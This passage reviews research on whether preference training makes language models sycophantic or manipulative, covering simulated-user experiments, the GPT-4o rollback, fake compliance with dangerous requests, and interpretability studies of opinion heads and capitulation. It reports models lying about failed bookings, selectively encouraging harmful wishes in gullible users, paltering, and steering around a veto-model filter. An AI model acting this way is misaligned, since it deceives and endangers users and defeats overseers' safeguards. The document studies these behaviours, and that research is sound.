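To summarise how closely the claims followed the facts, they used a statistic called Cramér's V. With three kinds of fact and three kinds of claim (the product has the feature, it doesn't, or the assistant isn't sure), it is

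V = √( χ² / 2n ).

Here n is the number of answers, and χ² measures how far the results differ from what we would expect if the claims were unrelated to the facts. V is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the claims follow the facts perfectly. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

The model might have lost track of the facts instead of ignoring them. To check, Liang and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions about the facts and took the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. These beliefs shifted less than the claims did. The correlation between belief and claim also weakened, which raised an index of indifference to truth, defined as 1 minus the size of that correlation, by 0.285. They interpret this as the model no longer being committed to reporting what it believed, more than as confusion about the facts.

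This looks like rerouting, in which information stays in the model but drives different outputs. However, the beliefs were identified from the model's answers to another set of questions, not from its activations. They are also about televisions, whereas the concern about RLHF involves the model's representation of what the customer is trying to achieve.

Training also increased *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. An answer to Maya would palter if it named only the candle shops that had succeeded. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop but by only 7.9% on a separate set of scenarios covering 100 different assistant roles, so much of what the model had learned was specific to selling. Purchase scores were 0.49 lower for paltering answers than for otherwise similar ones before training, and 0.89 lower after it. Another language model labelled the answers. It matched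 the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but those raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

The false claims about features come closer to manipulation than anything in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The assistant had access to the truth, the customer couldn't check, and the claim led to a bad purchase. But a crude habit of saying yes whenever anyone asked about a feature would explain most of these claims. It would earn much the same ratings, and the assistant would need to represent only the question, not the person's hopes. The trained model was a little subtler than that, since it still denied that the product had the feature in 26% of cases where the feature was absent, compared with 1% where it was present.

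### Manipulating only the people it works on

The exploiting answer to Maya is aimed at someone who hopes for praise, whereas a model with a habit of saying yes says it to every customer. Williams and colleagues tested whether training could produce manipulation that depends on the user. They simulated all of the users, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and decided what these users would reward.

The model in training was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost all situations. In each round, the current version talked to simulated users, and the researchers labelled the conversations that pleased users most as thumbs-up and those that pleased them least as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs individually rated answers instead of pairs.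 The next round began with the updated model. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encouraging it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Hearing nothing about the error | Claiming success, or talking the user out of the trip |
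| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agreeing even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers partly built this result in by writing users who rewarded harmful answers, and they say the advice setting is unrealistic. But they were surprised by how quickly a model could unlearn its safety training, which they had not built in.

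The next experiment is harder to dismiss, because most users gave sensible feedback. In the therapy chats, each simulated user had a background written by another language model. It included hints that a few users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

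This fits the theory, in which the best policy treats each kind of prompt separately. The effect also appeared when other cues distinguished the two groups, so the prompt didn't need to say that these users were gullible. The model could therefore have learned to respond to certain phrases without using its representation of the user.

The case for calling this manipulation is strong in other respects. The model selectively encouraged people to do things that would harm them, and its messages never mentioned that it was treating them differently. A developer could also easily miss this behaviour, because the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

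Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people would give feedback like this, which seems likely. But the gullible users are the weak point of the experiment. They gave this feedback reliably and came with a cue the model could use to identify them, whereas real people are far less consistent. Paid annotators would be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

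### Reasons the model gave

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by asking a trained model to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. The model had not used a scratchpad during training. They compared its reasoning about the same person under two backgrounds, one describing the person as gullible and the other as independent.

With gullible users, the model's reasoning nearly always justified the harmful answer, almost always by appealing to the user's well-being. It often included a plan to deceive or steer the user, supposedly for their own good. In rare cases the stated motive was openly harmful. Sometimes the model misread the user's situation to make the justification work. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can find elaborate reasons for what they already want to do.

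Some of these traces read like the reasoning or planning that Carroll and colleagues count as intent. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them, because a model's written reasoning need not be what produces its answer. The traces also contain few plans to obtain a thumbs-up, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the concern. If they are accurate, the model was mostly pursuing a distorted idea of the user's good rather than a high rating. If not, they are little evidence of what it was pursuing.

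### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

Developers would presumably add safeguards when training on user feedback, so Williams and colleagues tested two. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in the therapy chats, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

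They also had GPT-4o-mini act as a *veto model*, which read the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. This often reduced harm, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto model stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the trained model learned instead to make users doubt whether they should travel at all, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. The veto model had trouble recognising this as harmful, and a person might easily mistake it for friendly concern.

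In the therapy and political settings, the veto model removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A filter on Maya's conversations might fail in the same way. It could remove every false claim about candle subscriptions but keep answers that never mention the advertising budget, and those answers would keep getting thumbs-up.

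### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Language models are also trained on real people's reactions, and Meta has published a controlled experiment on this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from the company's chatbot to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Two other reward models judged helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions.

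The researchers randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the version with the largest weight received 28% more. Users give about one heart per thousand messages, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per ten thousand messages.

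The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training optimised too strongly for hearts, the model also began to end its replies with repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use the heart to close a conversation warmly, so the model had presumably learned to say goodbye to prompt one. Scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. This may be partly because people seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model penalised refusals even when they were right.

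The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this is good evidence that rewarding real users' reactions changes a model's behaviour in ways that attract those reactions. It is poor evidence of manipulation, because the farewells are a visible and mostly harmless trick to get a heart, and Han and colleagues measured only reactions, not whether users came away with false beliefs or made worse decisions.

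If 2% of users were susceptible, as in the simulation, and gave hearts at the usual rate, a million messages would yield only about 20 hearts from them. A company with hundreds of millions of users would collect many more, but they would still be a weak signal compared with the simulation's labels.

The other case involves ChatGPT, a widely used product. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

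The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

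OpenAI's checks before the release gave little warning. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. A user trial like this can't catch an answer that works by pleasing people, because it measures whether they are pleased.

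The episode shows that the conditions in the theory can occur in a real product. Real ratings fed into the reward, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no comparison that separated their effects.

It is also unclear whether the model was manipulating anyone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy broadly enough to include exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better. Under that description, there is almost no difference between sycophancy and manipulation. Under the narrower definition, urging someone toward an impulsive decision could be manipulative if it worked by exploiting their mood. OpenAI published nothing showing that the model did this to get better ratings, or that it treated susceptible people differently.

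### A comparison that found no increase

If training on human preferences made models dishonest in general, the effect should also show up where flattery isn't involved. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports one such case, in which a model pretends to comply with a dangerous request. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to synthesise toxic chemicals that do not exist.

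In one study, more than 80 models received harmful requests along with three explicit options: refuse, comply, or write a fake answer that only looked harmful. The instructions included an example of each option and arguments for it. Some models often chose the fake answer, while others almost never did, even within the same family.

To find out whether preference training caused the faking, the researchers compared versions of Tülu 3 and MiroThinker, another open model, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The earlier versions faked slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the GPT-4o episode, this comparison isolates one stage of post-training, and it gives no sign that DPO increased faking.

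This is limited evidence against the concern about Maya. The preference stage used DPO, which gives a model less chance than reinforcement learning does to discover new tactics. The instructions also gave the models the deceptive option, whereas the shop assistant and the therapy chatbot had to find their tactics in training. Two model families are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

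More importantly, the deception serves a different purpose. A model that fakes dangerous instructions withholds help from someone who may want to hurt people. Raters who value safety might reward that or prefer a plain refusal, so there is no particular reason to expect faking to win more approval. The same researchers found that a model's tendency to fake was unrelated to how often it lied on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when they have an incentive to. A model's honesty toward a would-be poisoner is therefore weak evidence of whether it would tell Maya that her advertising budget is missing.

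## What does post-training change inside the model?

Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model agrees out of habit or because of a calculation about the user, so several groups have looked inside models before, during and after post-training. Their usual test is a quiz question that the model answers correctly until a user says something like "I think the answer is B". Most of the questions are multiple choice, so that researchers can read the model's preference from the probabilities of the letters A to D. The model can switch to the user's answer just by responding to the claim in the text, without representing what the user hopes for, and agreeing with a wrong guess in a quiz is not manipulation.

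### Small changes to existing features

In an early case study, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the features that produce toxic text, while leaving those features in the network.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through training. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints (copies saved during training), because separate autoencoders would number their features arbitrarily, making them impossible to compare. They then measured how active each feature was at each point.

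Researchers trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. Only around ten features changed much, and the changes were largest in the late layers. Features for arithmetic signs, mathematical typesetting and breaks between steps became more active, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. When only answers in the required format counted, adding the strengthened features to the starting model raised its score from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. When any correct answer counted, the score changed only modestly, so most of the early improvement came from better presentation of answers the model could already find. Much longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

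The changes may also depend on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributes when the model solves maths problems. In three pairs of models, reinforcement learning generally strengthened these contributions and spread them over more connections. In a fourth pair, DPO had weak or inconsistent effects. That pair came from a different model family, which could also explain the difference. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a result about DPO holds for RLHF with a reward model.

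### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

If patching a component restores the right answer, the component may have carried the user's opinion, or it may simply deliver whatever answer the model has reached. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, using factual questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly alone but got wrong once the user had stated a wrong opinion. For each question they also wrote a version with no opinion, in which the right answer and a wrong one swapped letters. If the right answer, helium, moves from D to B, the model should answer B. A component that delivers answers should matter both for this change and for the change that an opinion causes, while a component that carries the opinion should matter only for the second.

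The researchers patched activations from the plain question into each of the other versions. Let Δ be the model's score for its original letter minus its score for the changed letter. The effect of a patch is

(Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ on the plain question − Δ before patching),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

When only the letters had changed, patching the residual stream at the last token had almost no effect before layer 17 of 32. When the prompt included an opinion, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. So the opinion reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval.

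Individual attention heads divided in the same way. Some early heads, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, had an effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Later heads, called *answer heads*, had an effect with or without a stated opinion, and their effects in the two cases were closely correlated (0.85, against 0.26 for early heads). Patching four opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Mistral and Gemma models also had opinion heads, but the signal was spread over more of them.

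Opinion heads do more than copy an answer letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, and again when the user described hydrogen without naming it. Chen and colleagues also moved the output of single heads into prompts about unrelated questions. An answer head's output carried its answer into the new prompt, while an opinion head's output had only about a fifth as much effect. The opinion head's output seems to point to whichever option the user prefers, which means little in another prompt.

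An objection that offers no alternative answer, such as "Are you sure?", works differently. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same in both cases, and several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer and apparently suppressed it. If Maya says she believes 400 subscribers is realistic, and later asks whether the model is sure about its criticism, the two messages may act through largely different parts of the network.

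### The same heads in the base model

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest answer heads were the same in both models, so at least part of this mechanism existed before post-training. The answer heads had an average effect of about 0.12 in both models. But the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the assistant and only 0.051 in the base model.

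Picking heads because they are strong in the assistant biases that comparison in the assistant's favour, but the paper's other figures suggest that the increase is still real. Regressing the assistant's effects on the base model's gives a slope of 1.33 and a correlation of 0.68 for early heads. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the effects of early heads varied about twice as widely in the assistant (1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 2). For late heads the ratio is close to 1.

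The comparison covers one pair of models and all of Meta's post-training at once, so it can't isolate RLHF. It also used a bare claim, "The answer is (B)", for both models instead of an explicit user opinion, because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" is. The claim appeared inside a chat template for the assistant and as plain text for the base model.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They tested four kinds of *cue*, meaning text that points to a wrong option without giving evidence. The cues were a user's opinion, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. In three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that these cues had changed. Patching random sets of eight heads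 reversed at most 8%.

The researchers then took the SFT version of Tülu 3, which was trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base, and copied in the base model's weights that determine what six of these heads attend to and output. If post-training had built cue-following into those weights, the copy should have removed it. Instead, the model chose the cued answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. Copying early layers from the trained model into the base did increase cue-following, so the method can detect a change. Together, these results are good evidence that the difference lies outside the six heads' copied weights.

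Different cues may share this circuit because some of its heads deliver any answer, whatever the cue. In Llama, one of the circuit's most important heads is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. The circuit also mattered much less outside multiple choice. When models answered open trivia questions, patching it reversed 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama, where patching random heads did almost as well. The opinion heads kept more of their effect on trivia, perhaps because the method for finding them excluded heads that only deliver answers.

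### Two hundred ordinary examples

If the base model already has these heads, it is less clear why training it as an assistant makes it follow cues in a chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. They then gave it 400 prompts whose cues had misled Meta's finished assistant. It chose the wrong option in 86% to 94% of cases, up from a little over 20%. The SFT version of Tülu 3, trained on about a million examples, did so in 80%. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code raised the base model's rate to between 81% and 91%.

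Patching the eight attention heads that mattered most in Meta's assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers in the models trained on general examples. The fine-tuning therefore mostly led the models to use existing heads in a new format.

Even without further training, eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's figure from 22% to 69% on a similar set of prompts. The user and assistant markers made a difference. On 41 prompts that the model answered correctly after dialogue in either format, the cue changed 46% of answers when the turns were marked and none when the same texts were in plain question-and-answer form. The sample was small, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

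A developer could thus make a model follow users' cues just by teaching it to act as an assistant, without rewarding agreement. An assistant that endorses Maya's 400 subscribers may have picked up this tendency before RLHF began. We could then learn very little about RLHF from evidence that assistants are sycophantic and base models aren't.

### What the final stage adds

Tülu 3 and another open family, OLMo-2, have public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO and final checkpoints by *susceptibility*, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option it points to. Susceptibility was higher after the final stage in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter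 version of Tülu 3, where the final stage changed the weights only 1/45 as much as it did in the 8-billion version.

The increase in susceptibility to users' opinions depends on how the opinions are worded. In Tülu 3 8B, susceptibility to mild suggestions, ranging from hedged guesses to "I think the answer is B", rose by 7.5 points. Susceptibility to the benchmark's standard suggested answers rose by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The largest increase in this model, 13 points, came from worked examples with wrong labels, which aren't opinions.

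To find where the change happened, the researchers exchanged *attention patterns*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They ran the DPO model with the final model's patterns in six middle layers, then did the reverse. The result is the share of the difference that the swap moves:

M = (susceptibility after the swap − own susceptibility) / (other model's susceptibility − own susceptibility).

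M, which is 1 if the swap makes a model as susceptible as the other one, was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions and both families. In Tülu 3 8B the six layers are 10 to 15, and Chen and colleagues saw the opinion appear from about layer 12 in an assistant with the same base model. The two results may well concern the same step.

One of the controls failed. The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any random set of layers, but in Tülu, random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74%, about as much as the middle layers. When they excluded that layer in a second round, none of 20 new random sets in either family moved as much as 30%. The middle layers are probably special, but the difference also passes through layer 17, so a change in either place can reproduce it.

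Sensitivity to cues increased in this final stage even though it used RLVR, which doesn't reward a rater's approval. Such an increase therefore doesn't require rewarding approval, which is the main difficulty for the concern about RLHF. The DPO stage is closer to RLHF. In Zephyr, whose training ends with DPO, susceptibility rose by 4.9 points at that stage, but the test covered only 100 items and the increase wasn't significant.

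### Why papers disagree about base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 test of OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy. In July 2026, Gupta and four co-authors reported that base models barely followed cues, but by October three of the five had reported that most base models follow cues in plain text.

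The prompt format accounts for some of this. The table shows how often a cue changed an answer in the October experiments. It counts only questions that both the base model and its finished assistant got right without the cue.

| Model | Plain text: base → assistant | Chat format: base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% |
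| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% |

Post-training seems to create the problem of abandoning correct answers in four models when they are tested in chat format, but in plain text it reduces the problem in most of them. Four of the base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The few questions left for comparison are also unrepresentative.

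Yao and colleagues found that the chat template neither creates nor removes the behaviour, which seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues' result. But Yao and colleagues began the model's reply with "Answer:" in both the chat and plain-text formats, while Gupta and colleagues appear to have given base models such a marker only in plain text. That marker may be enough to get a base model to answer properly in a chat.

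#### Firm answers and strong suggestions

A second difficulty is that the rate of changed answers depends on both how far a suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Yao and colleagues measure firmness by the *gap*, which is the log probability of the model's own answer minus the log probability of the option the user names. The *push* is the gap before the suggestion minus the gap after it. The model can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

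Suppose two models think that Maya's shop will have fewer than 100 subscribers, and she suggests 400:

| | "Fewer than 100" | "400" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Base model, after | 30% | 45% | −0.4 |
| Assistant, before | 96% | 1% | 4.6 |
| Assistant, after | 70% | 20% | 1.3 |

Maya's suggestion pushed the assistant more than twice as far as the base model (3.3 versus 1.5), but only the base model changed its answer. Someone who counted only changed answers would miss the larger push and conclude that post-training had fixed the problem.

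Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from five open model families. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over its second-ranked answer by a factor of two to twenty. This larger lead explains much of why post-trained models change their answers less often in a single message, even where suggestions push them just as hard.

Every base model already responded to who was speaking, and a professor's claim generally moved it further than an unreliable stranger's. The researchers picked ten such comparisons, and the direction was the same in each base model and its finished assistant in 196 of 200 cases. But just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Much of what looks like deference in base models is therefore closer to priming, with a fairly small adjustment for who is speaking.

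In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, post-training greatly increased the influence of a professor or of the user's own opinion. In the Llama-3.1 family, it left both roughly unchanged. That result qualifies the finding about Llama's opinion heads. Chen and colleagues measured each head's effect as a share of the model's total shift, so post-training may have concentrated an opinion's influence in these heads without increasing the total much.

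#### Agreeing with a claim and giving up an answer

The results for sycophancy in conversation were different. After a model answered a question, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They grouped the questions by the original gap so they could compare models at similar levels of firmness. The three base models with usable results gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every group and almost none of their firmest. Finished assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

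Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", every post-trained version of OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5's assistant was the exception and kept about three quarters of them. Yao and colleagues call the usual pattern compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should resist more when it was more certain.

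They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while capitulation to an objection comes from post-training. The two model families with public intermediate stages showed different patterns. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after SFT, and preference training with DPO then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree about where capitulation begins. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training, most of them from pretraining. In one item the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because he has a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in half the trials and "acceptable" in the other half. The user then objects or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation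 is the difference

P(model drops the verdict after an objection) − P(model drops it after a neutral remark).

In most of the 30 model lines, models already capitulated to opposing opinions before post-training. The rate of capitulation typically changed by 11 percentage points between the base model and the finished assistant, rising in some lines and falling in others.

The planted verdict is probably an important reason for the disagreement. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model would abandon its own correct answer. Huang and Cai attributed a verdict to the model that it may never have favoured, so an objection may simply have let it drop that verdict. They also gave their base models plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models handle more easily than a chat template. Models may also give up moral verdicts more easily than factual claims, although Huang and Cai checked some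 of their findings on factual claims too.

Models called "base" also differ considerably. Developers now often add instructions and answers late in pretraining. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of such data being added. In Apertus 8B, whose pretraining data also included some instructions, capitulation stayed low until SFT, while K2-Horizon capitulated from its earliest public checkpoint. Two papers that test "base models" can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken.

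### The same amount of yielding on different questions

The average effect of objections on a model can stay the same while the questions on which it gives way change. Huang and Cai measured how strongly an objection affected a model's verdict on each of 240 moral items, and tested how well the pattern in an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the finished model. They first accounted for the verdicts that the earlier checkpoint dropped even without pressure, since the two might resemble each other only in those.

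Base models predicted very little of the rest. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while another assistant trained from the same base removed only 19%. On the peanut item, the chance that the Hermes-3 assistant would drop its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion. For Meta's assistant, which has the same base, it rose from 49% to 60%.

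SFT established part of each finished model's pattern, and most of it was in place by the end of DPO. Reinforcement learning after DPO usually changed little. Gupta and colleagues measured stronger cue effects after the final stage, which is compatible with this result because a model can become somewhat more susceptible on much the same questions. We can't tell from these figures whether preferences caused the pattern, because a DPO checkpoint is bound to resemble the model trained from it.

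When a model gives in to objections matters more to Maya than how often it does so on average. A model that usually keeps its answer may still give in whenever the subject is someone's own business plan. Average scores on quiz questions wouldn't show this, and neither would tests of a different assistant built on the same base model.

### Supplying the sycophancy during training

Comparing checkpoints shows what changed, but not what training would have done under other conditions. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, intervened during training. They used three Qwen3.5 base models and free-form answers to requests in seven areas, including bad plans that deserve criticism. This setup is closer to Maya's situation than any quiz.

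The researchers instructed a model to write a sycophantic answer and an independent answer to each request. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature whose activity differed most between the two. Adding this feature to the 2-billion-parameter model while the model wrote turned 88% of initially independent answers sycophantic. Base models thus already contain a direction that can produce sycophancy. Kwon similarly used probes to find a sender's intent in base models.

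Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. At every training step they changed the activations to

h′ = h + β·v,

where v is the direction of the feature and β sets the strength. They removed the addition before testing. A positive β supplies some of the sycophancy from outside, so the weights should need to learn less of it. In the largest model, sycophantic answers were 53.5 percentage points less common than after ordinary fine-tuning, a reduction of 62%. A modest negative β had the opposite effect and left the models more sycophantic.

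The best evidence that training normally uses this direction is that adding the vector with a positive or negative sign had opposite effects. If the vector merely disturbed learning, its sign shouldn't matter so much. At small strengths, random features produced a weaker contrast between positive and negative signs. But at higher strengths in the largest model, random features reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did, so a reduction alone is weak evidence that training uses this direction.

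The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, on answers that the researchers had chosen for their sycophancy. It involved no reward model or rater, so it doesn't show that RLHF would use the same direction. The technique of adding the feature might not transfer to reinforcement learning either, because it would make the model write more flattering answers, which training might then reward.

Less sycophantic models were also not consistently better at refusing harmful requests. In the largest model, the 62% reduction in sycophancy came with only a 2% relative increase in refusals. Sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests therefore seem to be partly separate, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other.

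### Which kinds of rewiring are these?

Only some of these papers describe the changes in comparable terms, so the classification below is an interpretation.

| Finding | Training involved | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic features remain but no longer drive the output (Lee and colleagues) | DPO | Rerouting |
| Features for layout become more active (Du and colleagues) | RLVR | Retuning |
| Connections contribute more strongly on maths problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Mostly reinforcement learning | Probably retuning |
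| Opinion heads account for more of the shift (Chen and colleagues) | All post-training | Retuning |
| Existing heads begin to follow cues in chat format (*Many Biases, One Circuit*) | SFT | Retuning, in a new context |
| Cues have more influence through the middle layers (*Many Biases, One Circuit*) | RLVR | Retuning |
| Assistants weigh sources in much the same order as base models (Yao and colleagues) | All post-training | Retuning |
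| Models give up their own answers when users object (Yao and colleagues) | Present after SFT | Retuning or new construction |
| Models yield on different questions (Huang and Cai) | SFT and DPO | Unclear, as the evidence is mainly behavioural |
| Supplying a sycophancy feature reduces what the weights learn (Wang and colleagues) | SFT | Probably retuning |

The change that would worry Maya most is in how the model uses what it infers about her hopes. None of these experiments could have detected that change, because none measured what a person wants. A stronger opinion circuit would make the model more likely to accept her figure of 400 subscribers, but it would have the same effect for someone who had typed the number carelessly and didn't mind being corrected.

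Experiments show little sign of re-encoding either, though few of them tested for it. Huang and Cai cite work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found that sycophancy directions from early in pretraining still steer models after post-training. If post-training had thoroughly re-encoded sycophancy, the old directions would probably have stopped working.

Capitulation is the best candidate for a behavior that post-training creates. It was rare in the base models that Yao and colleagues could test, and a bare objection acts through different attention heads than a stated opinion does. But Chen and colleagues compared the base model and the assistant only on stated claims, so the heads that suppress the original answer may also come from pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to patch base models in conversations where those models do capitulate, which Huang and Cai's planted verdicts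 could supply.

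## Does manipulation depend on the model's picture of the person?

Training might teach a model to sound confident and warm, write at length and agree, just because raters liked these habits in nearly everyone's conversations. Maya would then get the same flattery as someone who had asked for blunt criticism. The concern about RLHF holds only if the model's representation of what she hopes for causes the manipulative answer.

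The toy network from earlier left out the missing advertising budget with probability σ(b + u·p), where p is 1 if the network represents the person as hoping for praise. Now add a term c·s, where s is 1 if the message contains a telltale phrase such as "really proud". Three different networks can then treat Maya identically:

| What drives the omission | Weights | Maya | Someone who wants bluntness | Maya, with p set to 0 |
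|---|---|---|---|---|
| General habit | b = 1, c = 0, u = 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Telltale phrase | b = −3, c = 4, u = 0 | 73% | 5% | 73% |
| User model | b = −3, c = 0, u = 4 | 73% | 5% | 5% |

We can't tell these networks apart by counting their manipulative answers to people like Maya. Comparing how they treat different users shows which one has the general habit, but we have to change p inside the network to tell the phrase detector from the user model.

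### How far general habits can go

Research on political persuasion offers the best support for the explanation by general habits. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions in conversations with people in the UK. Across three experiments, 76,977 participants rated their agreement before and after the conversations. Giving the model information about the person, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, added 0.43 percentage points to the effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence made more difference, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

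The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. Elsewhere in the data, an extra claim was associated with only about 0.3 points of persuasion, so most of the gain remains unexplained. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

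So a model can become more persuasive, and more misleading, with very little tailoring. But the models without extra information could still adapt to what people revealed in the conversation, so the small benefit of personalising doesn't show that they ignored the person. The models were also rewarded for changing people's opinions rather than for winning their approval, and someone's view of a policy may offer less to exploit than her pride in her own shop.

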